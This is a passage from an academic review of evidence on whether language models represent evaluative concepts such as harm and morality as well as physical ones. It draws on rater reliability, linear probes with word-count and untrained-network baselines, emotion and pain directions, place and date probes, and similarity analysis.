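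Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, estimated the reliability of these ratings so that they could judge language models against them. Across the 14 dimensions, their estimates run from 0.62 for polarity to 0.91 for visual form. The limits on a model's score are the square roots, about 0.79 and 0.95. A model that scored 0.70 on both would therefore have done better on polarity, the dimension closer to evaluation, reaching 89 percent of the attainable score there and 73 percent on visual form.

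That result depends on the reliability estimates, and Troche and colleagues had published much higher ones for the same ratings. With their figures the tie returns:

| Dimension | Source of the estimate | Reliability | Limit | A score of 0.70 as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Chlapanis and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.79 | 89% |
| Visual form | Chlapanis and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.95 | 73% |
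| Polarity | Troche and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.95 | 74% |
| Visual form | Troche and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.97 | 72% |

The two estimates probably differ because some people give high ratings to everything. Chlapanis and colleagues had only the mean and spread of the ratings for each word, so their method counts such habits as noise, while the method Troche and colleagues used can exclude them. People probably differ more in how readily they connect words with their own feelings than in how readily they connect them with shapes, which would explain why the estimates differ so much for polarity and so little for visual form. But only about 24 people rated each word. If different people rated different words, their habits did add noise to the averages, and the lower estimate may be closer to the truth. On that estimate, 100 raters per word would have raised the reliability of polarity to about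 0.87 and the limit to 0.93, removing most of the difference between polarity and visual form.

Chlapanis and colleagues also treat the reliability itself as the ceiling, describing it as the highest correlation to be expected from a noiseless model. By the derivation above, a perfect model would exceed this ceiling, scoring 0.79 on polarity against a supposed maximum of 0.62. Their average ceiling across the 14 dimensions is about 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix. Since the square root of 0.78 is 0.88, the main text's figure is close to the correct limit. The choice of ceiling affects the conclusion, because their best model's average score of 0.76 is 97 percent of the lower ceiling but 85 percent of the higher one.

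### Bookends, tomatoes and a striped horse

People sometimes disagree even about physical categories. For *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had thirty students judge 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that 17 percent of the answers in that experiment went against the majority, and 12 percent changed after a month. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have matched only 83 percent of the individual answers.

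Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found that for 324 of them, between 5 and 95 percent of the answers were "yes". Individuals also tended to change their answers on the items that divided the group. The proportion of disputed items is a poor guide to everyday life because the lists included many doubtful cases. But it does show that researchers can easily find borderline cases of physical categories.

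When Verheyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 60 Belgian students and mostly borderline items, the students changed 16 percent of their answers about fish, sports and tools. Seven students gave the same answers about fish both times, but none did for tools. This is a slight hint that people's boundaries are steadier for a biological category than for artefacts. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) recounts how the linguist William Labov found a similar uncertainty about artefacts using drawings. People named typical cups and bowls consistently but disagreed about vessels too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup.

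People can disagree even about questions that have a biological answer. Hampton describes an earlier experiment of his about an animal born to two zebras, which grew up on a special diet and came to look and behave exactly like a horse. Only a third of the participants said it was really a zebra. If researchers scored models against those answers, a model that classified the animal by parentage would lose marks for disagreeing with most people.

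### Photographs of frogs

The best-known record of human disagreement about everyday images is CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people sorted into ten categories such as frog, deer and truck. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that about 51 people labelled each photograph. They often agreed almost completely, and *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) notes that nearly all the answers for an image may fall on one label. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) gives exceptions: two people labelled an otherwise clear frog as a horse or a deer, and people were so divided over one photograph of a deer that their answers did not recover the right label.

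The near-agreement comes partly from how the researchers collected the labels. They removed participants who got fewer than 75 percent of the easy images right, according to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021). They also asked for a single label per image, so participants could not express doubt. When *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* let people spread probability over several labels, their answers covered more categories.

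These choices make it hard to compare disagreement about photographs with disagreement about harmful or toxic text. Removing someone who calls an obvious frog a truck removes noise, because that person is probably not paying attention. But someone who sees nothing harmful in a crude joke may have read it carefully and disagree, and removing people for such answers would make a concept of harm look more widely shared than it is. People who mislabel a blurry deer usually can't make out what is in the picture, and a sharper photograph would settle the matter, whereas those who disagree about the joke can all read the same words.

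The number of raters also affects measured agreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* reports that FER+, a set of photographs of faces labelled with one of eight expressions, has at most ten raters per image. One dissenter therefore shifts a label's share by at least 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 in CIFAR-10H. Researchers comparing disagreement about faces and frogs have to account for this difference before drawing conclusions about expressions as a concept.

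Some researchers score a model against the whole spread of human answers instead of the average or the majority. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) did this for image classifiers using cross-entropy, a measure closely related to the loss that language models minimize in training:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$, and $q_k$ is the probability the model gave it. Lower scores are better, and the best possible model sets $q$ equal to $p$. If everyone chose "frog", that model scores 0. If people split evenly between two labels, it scores 0.69, because the split makes individual answers unpredictable. A model would therefore look worse on a disputed concept than on an undisputed one even if it had learned both perfectly. Subtracting the best possible score from the actual one removes this effect.

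### When the average describes nobody

Some disagreement between raters is noise, and some comes from people applying the same word by different standards. Classical test theory treats all of it as noise around a single underlying rating. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) distinguishes two ways these standards can differ. Two people may both think that sports are strenuous activities but disagree about whether hiking is strenuous enough to count. Or one person may look for exertion and another for rules, so they will rank hiking and darts in opposite orders.

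Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, found such groups in five of the eight categories they studied. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80 percent of the time, but hiking only 40 percent. The other group did the reverse. If the groups were equally large, the combined figure for both darts and hiking would be about 60 percent. A model that gave 60 percent for each would match the average perfectly but miss that both groups agree darts and hiking are not equally good candidates.

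High reliability does not rule out the possibility that raters hold different concepts. Hampton and Passanisi cite work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou in which people rated how typical different members of a category were. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6, while one person's ratings on two occasions correlated at about 0.8. If the differences between people were only noise, individuals would have matched themselves no better than they matched others. Yet group averages can have a reliability above 0.90. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if individual raters' scores correlate at 0.4 with one another, the average of 30 raters has a reliability of 0.95. Reliability can be this high even when the raters hold two different concepts, because a second group with the same mixture of people will arrive at nearly the same averages.

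Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the different concepts behind a single word. They asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and asked each question twice. People repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time, though they may have remembered it because both questions came in the same sitting. Two people picked at random agreed about half the time. After allowing for inconsistent answers, a statistical model sorted samples of about 100 people into 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Opinions of politicians are full of evaluation, though politicians are not themselves evaluative concepts, so the result suggests that evaluation adds to the variety but is not its only source. Participants also overestimated how many others would share their answers. A researcher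 who labels test cases alone may make the same mistake and not notice that some of them are disputed.

Retesting does not cleanly separate noise from differing concepts, because a person may have more than one concept of the same category. Someone may think of fish as a zoologist would on one day and as a cook would on another. Verheyen and colleagues found that 73 percent of their students seemed to switch standards between sessions for at least one of six categories.

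The same problem arises with everyday beliefs. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) scored 4,407 statements by how widely people agreed about them, using verdicts from 2,046 people. The reliability of these scores was 0.60, and the best language model correlated with them at 0.43. If 0.60 is the reliability of the full panel's scores, the limit on a model's correlation is 0.77, and the best model reached 56 percent of it. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects real differences in belief as well as noise. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and asking more people might only confirm that opinion is divided.

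Averaging harm ratings can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose half the raters give a surgeon's incision the lowest harm rating, 1, because it helps the patient, and the other half give it 7 because it wounds the patient. The average is 4, the same as for a mild insult that everyone rates 4. A model that learned only the averages would treat the incision and the insult alike. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the spread of ratings and, where they can identify groups with different standards, scoring the model against each group separately. They can also add information about the speaker to the model's input and check whether the predicted rating shifts toward that of the speaker's group. Without such information, the model should divide its probability for the incision between 1 and 7. If it still does so when the input says that the speaker counts every wound as a harm, it has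 learned how often people disagree but not what either group means by "harm".

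## Evidence from probes of internal activations

Disagreement among people barely limits most probe scores, because researchers usually train and test probes on clear cases. Nearly everyone would agree that "She betrayed the woman" is about a moral matter and "She greeted the woman" is not, so a perfect probe could score close to 100 percent, and many real probes do. But much cruder methods can also score well on clear cases, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with theirs.

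### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of stages called layers, and each layer produces its own list of activations $h$, on which a researcher can train a separate probe without altering the network. If the labels are "moral" and "neutral", a linear probe converts the list into a probability:

$$p(\text{moral}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and $w\cdot h$ measures how far along that direction a sentence lies. The constant $b$ sets the cut-off, since the probe labels a sentence "moral" whenever $w\cdot h$ is greater than $-b$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A probe can therefore fail on new sentences by ranking them badly along the direction, or by ranking them well but putting the cut-off in the wrong place.

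For a quantity such as latitude, researchers usually fit a ridge regression:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \;\|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one place, and the same row of $Y$ holds its latitude and longitude. The first term measures the probe's errors. The second penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values $y_i$ that the predictions $\hat y_i$ account for:

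$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Perfect predictions score 1. Guessing the average $\bar y$ every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information, or even that the network's processing contributed to the score, because a sentence's label can often be predicted from its words alone.

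### What a score has to beat

Unseen sentences still share words with the training sentences, so a probe can succeed by memorizing which words went with which label. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies them. In a control task, each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorizing words. Memorization explains little of a probe's success if it scores 97 percent on the real labels and 60 percent on the random ones, but may explain nearly all of it if the scores are 97 and 95.

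Another control is to probe an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the latitude and longitude of street intersections in Manhattan with an $R^2$ of 0.988. Probing an untrained network of the same design still gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. An untrained network has learned nothing about Manhattan, so that part of the score must have come from the inputs and the probe.

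The most useful comparison for a probe on whole sentences is a classifier that sees only the text. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, a post-trained model, to tell moral questions about a rule from moral questions about outcomes. The probe got every question right when the wording followed familiar templates, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 newly worded questions, the probe got 19 right (59 percent), no word-counting classifier scored above 50 percent, and a handwritten list of keywords scored 75 percent. Random guessing would do at least as well as the probe about one time in five.

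In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used probes on two large post-trained models to predict which of five ethical theories each reasoning step drew on. The probes' predictions were 17 to 22 percent closer to the labels than those of a baseline that used only the step number. Because the baseline ignored the words in each step, this improvement does not show that the probes detected anything beyond vocabulary.

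### Six kinds of moral sentence

The most detailed evidence about base models comes from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues sort moral concerns into six foundations: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation, and liberty/oppression. The dataset has 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each foundation. Each pair contains a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A language model wrote the candidate sentences from handwritten examples, and automatic checks filtered them.

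Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each foundation at every layer of three OLMo models, base models from the research institute Ai2 with between 1.5 and 7.3 billion weights. In the smallest model, every foundation's probe classified all its held-out sentences correctly at its best layer. But the test was so small that even 16 right answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 79 percent. Picking the best of 16 layers also makes a perfect score more likely. Much of the accuracy can also be matched using word counts alone. In a companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson found that a word-counting classifier can reach 86 percent on the same set of pairs.

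The study's main interest is in how the six directions relate to one another. It compares each pair of directions by their cosine:

$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

The cosines between the six probes' directions were all positive and averaged 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. They would be close to 1 if the model had only one general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as six unrelated things. The six directions therefore have something in common but are distinct. The other two models gave similar figures.

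Reblitz-Richardson showed that probes can share a component merely because each contrasts something striking with something bland. Probes for six non-moral concepts had an average cosine of 0.53 when all were contrasted with the same 40 neutral statements. The average fell to 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, as the moral foundations did, even though all six probes still reached perfect accuracy at their best layer. So the figure for the moral foundations does not come from the way the sentences were paired.

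The comparison is also less fair because the six foundations are all moral concepts, while the six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have no obvious connection with one another. Probes for six kinds of animal, each with its own matched neutral sentences, might well share a component too. Until someone tests this, the contrast between 0.26 and 0.013 shows that the moral directions are related, but not that models organize moral concepts differently from physical ones.

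In Haidt's theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. The theory therefore also predicts that directions should be closer within each trio than between the two. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this. The most consistent grouping put care with sanctity, which is in the other trio.

The test could not have reached the customary 0.05 significance level on any data. There are only ten ways to split six items into two trios, so the predicted split would rank first by chance one time in ten, and the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. In the smallest model, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten, which is mild evidence against the grouping. The absence of the grouping would not prove that the model has the concepts wrong, though, because the theory is one contested account of how people's moral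 concerns fit together.

Reblitz-Richardson also rebuilt the directions from 30 short vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on people. The new directions were only slightly similar to the originals, with a cosine of 0.19 for care and between 0.07 and 0.21 across all six foundations. Low similarity is unsurprising because five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, but the results provide little evidence that both sets of sentences pick out the same concept of harm.

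### A topic or a boundary

A probe can separate moral sentences from neutral ones using any signal that a sentence concerns the sort of thing people praise or blame, so its success shows only that the model detects this topic. Many cut-offs would work equally well, because no test sentence lies between a betrayal and a greeting. A probe for sentences about birds would have the same weakness if it were tested against sentences about furniture, since a perfect score would not show how it classified bats.

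The labels also don't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. A surgeon's incision, a parent's punishment and a mugging all concern harm, so a probe for the topic of harm should respond to all three. The training doesn't require the probe to determine whether the incision *is* a harm.

Another possible explanation is that the shared component reflects emotional charge rather than morality, since sentences about betrayal, cheating and oppression are more upsetting than their neutral partners. Sentiment was the only emotional concept among the six non-moral ones, so the comparison cannot show whether several emotional concepts would share a direction. A better control would train probes on several kinds of upsetting but blameless events, such as floods, illnesses and the death of a pet, each with matched neutral sentences. If the average cosine similarity between these probes were also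 near 0.26, there would be no reason to call the shared component moral. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a control of this sort but did not run it.

The study contains some evidence about cut-offs. Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes to 300 dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For every foundation, the probe's direction ranked the dilemma above its neutral partner more than 95 percent of the time. The cut-offs learned from the simple sentences did much worse. Each probe's score was the share of moral sentences it labelled moral plus the share of neutral sentences it labelled neutral, minus 1, so that guessing scores 0. The authority and loyalty probes scored below 0.2, although the care and fairness probes did well.

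Reblitz-Richardson argues that activations shift with the style of the text, so a cut-off that works for short statements does not work for stories. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model has learned a concept's boundary, because the probe's boundary depends on its cut-off as well as its direction. If a probe misclassifies a borderline case, a researcher cannot immediately tell whether the error comes from the model's concept or the probe's calibration.

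In probes trained on the dilemmas themselves, on average about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of the two foundations in conflict, compared with 4 percent for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model represents the tension between moral claims rather than a verdict. But these probes were also trained only to separate dilemmas from neutral text, not justified acts from unjustified ones, so they could not have revealed a verdict even if the model represented one.

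### From charged words to context

Ai2 publishes copies of its models saved during training, so researchers can see when a probe can first read a distinction. In the companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 copies of the smallest OLMo model, saved over the first 36,000 training steps.

| Distinction | Example | Word counts alone | Step at which average accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
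|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral word | betrayed / greeted | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative word | excellent / terrible food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral or immoral in context | lied to protect / to humiliate | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical or not | handed the finished / finished the report | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The distinctions become readable in the same order in which word counts can separate them, so the early arrival of moral words shows mainly that they are easy to spot, not that models learn morality before grammar. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because word counts separate both distinctions about equally poorly. Only one of these distinctions is evaluative, yet they become readable at nearly the same time and level off at the same accuracy. This suggests that the difficulty depends on how much context a distinction requires, not on whether it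 is evaluative. However, grammar is not a physical category, and the 77 percent accuracy may reflect a limit of the probe rather than of the model.

The sentence pairs about context are the best test of moral content here, because both sentences in each pair describe the same action. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the four such patterns and tested them on the fourth, which used almost none of the same contrasting words. In the fully trained model, the probes averaged 85 percent accuracy on the unfamiliar pattern, compared with 60 percent for the word-counting classifier.

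This shows that the probes had not just memorized words, but not quite that the model had inferred the morality of each act from its context. A word counter treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, so it cannot apply what it learns about one to the other. A method that scored words by how pleasant their associations are might do better, but it would misjudge bread given to a "hungry" stranger rather than a "wealthy" one, where the less pleasant word makes the act kinder. The probes scored at least 80 percent on every pattern, including that one, which suggests that they used more than pleasantness.

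Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of how a concept changes during training. Reblitz-Richardson gave an early copy of the model further training on fables and fairy tales, on plain statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin, and the moral probe's accuracy ended at 74 or 75 percent each time. Adding random noise to the activations showed apparent changes during pretraining that accuracy had missed, but most of the effect came from the size of the activations. After correction for size, tolerance for noise barely changed between steps 4,000 and 36,000.

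### Pleasantness, emotion and pain

Other probes look for states that are relevant to judgments of harm but are not themselves judgments of harm. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used pairs of short scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. In one pair, someone eats either a sour apple or a capsule of laundry detergent. The researchers found the single direction along which the scenarios' activations varied most, rather than training a probe on the full activations. They used the human rankings only to decide which end was pleasant and where to put the cut-off.

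In an OpenAI model that converts text into lists of numbers, this one direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model that other researchers had trained on thousands of the rankings, scored 74.6 percent. With 300 directions, the best result was 81.8 percent. Within each family of models, larger models did at least as well as smaller ones.

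Pleasantness emerged with strikingly little guidance, though the choice of scenarios helped. The dataset was designed to vary pleasantness, so we would expect its items to differ mainly in that respect. It also excludes scenarios on which people substantially disagreed. And a pleasant moment is not the same as well-being. The deceived man in Kraut's example has a pleasant life, but the dataset does not measure whether his life is going well.

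Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic have since mapped emotions in much finer detail. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions that the story never names. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for the other emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direction along which the emotions differed most correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and the next at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how calm or agitated an emotion is. It also reports that adding the emotion directions to the model's activations changed its behaviour, which is evidence that the model uses them and does not merely contain them.

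Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the analysis on two smaller post-trained models and found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with arousal was less robust, reaching 0.45 with stories written by one of the models but at most 0.21 with stories written by the other. This variation is a reason for caution about any single figure. Valence is also a poor test of evaluative concepts, since "sunny" and "honest" can have the same score.

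Keeping the emotion's name out of the stories does not remove the vocabulary associated with it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well this vocabulary alone could identify the emotion. He used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which words tend to occur near which others. He represented each text by the average of its words' vectors, so word order made no difference and no network processed the text as a whole. On stories about 12 emotions, written by another model to the same instructions, this method chose the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing.

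Barenholtz also reanalysed a study of pain by Tagliabue and colleagues (2026), who probed 25 open models with sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". He scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pain sentence above a random control sentence (guessing scores 0.5). The language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00, and the averaged word vectors between 0.85 and 0.88. When the controls were intense but positive experiences, the word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71. The language models still separated pain from these experiences in every case, so they had learned something beyond averaged word associations.

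The pain study also gives reason to worry about emotional salience. When Tagliabue and colleagues contrasted pain with a mixture that included frightening and unhappy sentences, the pain direction had a cosine of only 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion. The cosine rose to 0.77 when they contrasted pain and negative emotion each with neutral sentences. The moral-foundation probes also used neutral contrasts, so a shared emotional charge could account for some or all of their average cosine of 0.26.

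### Places and dates

The best-known similar study of physical concepts is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of nearly 40,000 places to Llama-2 base models and fitted ridge regressions to predict each place's coordinates from the activations at the end of its name. With the largest model, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.91 for unseen places, and similar predictions of the death years of historical figures had an $R^2$ of 0.84. For locations within New York City, the $R^2$ was only 0.36, perhaps because many of the buildings are obscure.

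Later work has extended and qualified this finding. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested whether models treat longitude as a loop around the Earth, and found a correlation of 0.93, which suggests they may. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used photographs of landmarks. A model trained on images alone reached an $R^2$ of 0.39, while models trained on images with accompanying text reached 0.53 to 0.73. The comparison is imperfect because the second group had also trained for longer, but it suggests that a physical fact can be easier to learn from what people write than from pictures.

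Barenholtz applied his word vectors to Gurnee and Tegmark's data as well, so there is one baseline for physical facts and for feelings:

| What the probe recovers | Measure | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | $R^2$ | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Year of death | $R^2$ | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Pain or a control | AUC | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| One of 12 emotions | AUC | 0.84 to 0.88 | Not tested on these stories |

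The first two language-model figures are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The table shows that word associations explain a good part of the success with both sorts of content. The smaller gap for pain does not show that models rely more on word associations there, because the two measures use different scales, and a method can rank sentences almost perfectly without predicting any quantity well.

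The map is also coarser than its $R^2$ suggests. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average position of places in the correct country every time would give an $R^2$ of 0.96, which is higher than the language model's. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The probes are therefore much better at placing locations in the right country than at positioning them within it. The moral probes have the same limitation, since they sort sentences by topic and there is much less evidence about finer distinctions.

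Places and dates are physical facts rather than categories such as bird or gold, so they are about as loose a proxy for physical categories as valence is for evaluative ones.

### Probes on unfamiliar cases

If a probe has found a concept rather than a pattern of wording, it should work on new kinds of cases. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BACH-V*, using six open models and ten values, including courage, integrity, equality and curiosity. They trained each probe on abstract discussions of one value and then applied it to stories about concrete events. For example, they applied the curiosity probe to a story that never mentions curiosity, in which children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about the others. They also responded to the reasoning behind decisions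 that reflected the value.

Courage and integrity are thick concepts, so this experiment is more relevant here than ratings of pleasantness are. Zhang and colleagues also found that pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the models' judgments about events and their choices between actions, which suggests that the directions play some part in both. But a language model, GPT-4o, wrote the abstract discussions and scored every word for relevance, and other language models checked the probes' results on the stories. The experiment therefore measures agreement among models more than agreement with people. Word associations could also explain much of a probe's success in going from abstract to concrete text. In Barenholtz's emotion test, the vector for an emotion's name, without any training on stories, ranked stories about that emotion above others 75 to 80 percent of the time.

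Even if the transfer is genuine, it again concerns a topic. A story about a man who climbs an icy roof to fetch his hat is relevant to courage, but locating the boundary of the concept would require questions like whether he is brave or merely reckless.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result for probes trained to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probe for one small Google model correctly classified 99.6 percent of held-out requests from the training datasets, but only 29.5 and 34.2 percent of requests in two other collections of harmful requests. Larger models did not help, and for some combinations of model and data the probe recognized almost none of the new harmful requests. Classifiers that counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the familiar data, so the probes' near-perfect scores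 there were weak evidence that the models had a concept of harmfulness.

Each of the new collections contained only harmful requests, so 29.5 percent means that the probe called about 70 percent of them harmless. The same probe correctly passed 84.6 percent of the requests in an unfamiliar harmless collection. Adding the two success rates and subtracting 1, as for the moral dilemmas, gives 0.14, a little better than chance. The authority and loyalty probes did about as badly on the dilemmas, where their directions still ranked the texts correctly but their cut-offs failed. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures whether the same thing happened here.

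When asked directly whether a request was harmful, three post-trained models recognized 96 to 100 percent of the harmful requests in the two collections on which their probes had failed. The models could therefore draw a distinction that the probes missed. Post-training made little difference to the probes, which scored 33 to 47 percent on one of the new collections for base models and 34 to 43 percent for their post-trained versions.

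Before blaming the drop on harm being an evaluative concept, one would want to see a physical concept pass the same test. Place and time have had something like it. Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data and measured how often the probe put other places closer to a target's true position than the target itself. Barenholtz went further and left out whole continents, and also whole periods of history:

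| Concept | Unfamiliar cases | Score on familiar cases | Score on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (Wang and colleagues) | Two other harmful collections | 99.6% | 29.5% and 34.2% |
| Moral or immoral in context (Reblitz-Richardson) | A new sentence pattern | 86% | 85% |
| Question about a rule or an outcome (Shi) | New wording | 100% | 59% |
| Location (Gurnee and Tegmark) | New countries | Error of 0.07 | Error of 0.16, where chance is 0.5 |
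| Location (Barenholtz) | New continents | $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.89 | Below 0 |
| Year of death (Barenholtz) | New periods | $R^2$ of 0.78 | $R^2$ of 0.19 |

Probes for location transfer badly. On unseen continents, every method Barenholtz tried did worse than guessing the average position. On unseen countries, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes got the places' relative positions roughly right but their absolute positions wrong, which resembles the moral probes' good rankings and bad cut-offs. Large drops in performance therefore also occur for concepts that are not evaluative. They do not always occur for evaluative ones, since the one clear success in the table involves an evaluative distinction, whether an act is moral in context.

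The tests are too different to support a stronger conclusion. A probe trained without Africa has to predict coordinates for a region absent from its training data, whereas a harmfulness probe only has to recognize more members of a category. A closer comparison would be a probe for sentences about birds, trained on one collection of texts and tested on others with different topics and styles. No known study has tested such a probe alongside one for harm, so the drop from 99.6 percent cannot yet be attributed to harm being evaluative.

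## Evidence from ratings, similarity structure and free description

A probe can score poorly either because the model lacks the concept or because the cut-off is badly placed. Researchers can avoid the cut-off problem by asking models and people the same questions and comparing their answers. They have asked both to rate single words, judge which things are alike, and describe words freely. The results are mixed. In ratings, models from 2023 captured physical properties less well than emotional ones, but in free description even models from 2026 do worse on abstract words than on concrete ones.

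### Three words and three distances

Comparing ratings one dimension at a time can miss how concepts relate to one another. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, give the example of pasta, noodles and roses. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles because those two also share a taste and a look. Representational similarity analysis takes account of this by combining the ratings. Suppose that people and a model rate how strongly one experiences each thing by smell and by taste, from 0 to 5 (the numbers are invented):

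| Word | People (smell, taste) | Model (smell, taste) |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Noodles | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Roses | 5, 1 | 5, 2 |

If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the ratings of two words on dimension $k$, the distance between the words is

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}$$

Three words make three pairs:

| Pair | Distance for people | Distance for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.4 (closest) | 1.0 (closest) |
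| Noodles and roses | 4.2 (second) | 4.5 (furthest) |
| Pasta and roses | 4.5 (furthest) | 3.6 (second) |

The last step is to compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If $n$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then

$$\rho_s = 1-\frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\,(0+1+1)}{3\times 8} = 0.5$$

The model's ratings and people's ratings put the same pair closest, but they order the other two pairs differently. Researchers who compare activations instead of ratings often define distance as 1 minus the correlation between two lists of activations, then proceed in the same way.

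The analysis doesn't detect any difference that doesn't change the distances. If the model had rated everything one point higher for smell, its score would still be 0.5. A model could likewise match people's distances between potentially harmful acts but call many more of them harmful, because the score doesn't depend on the model's threshold for calling an act harmful.

### How pleasant a flower is, and how it feels

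Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google. They took the human ratings from two existing collections, to which 829 and 3,500 people had contributed, and sorted the 18 dimensions into three groups:

| Group | Dimensions | What raters judged about "flower" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | Valence, arousal, sense of control, size, gender association, concreteness, ease of imagining | For example, how easy it is to imagine |
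| Sensory | Sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste, sensations inside the body | For example, how much one experiences it by smelling |
| Motor | Foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, torso, rest of the head | For example, how much one experiences it through actions of the torso |

Valence is the only dimension in the first group close to evaluation, and valence ratings don't distinguish "honest" from "sunny". The experiment therefore compares physical properties with a mixed group that includes one loose proxy for evaluation.

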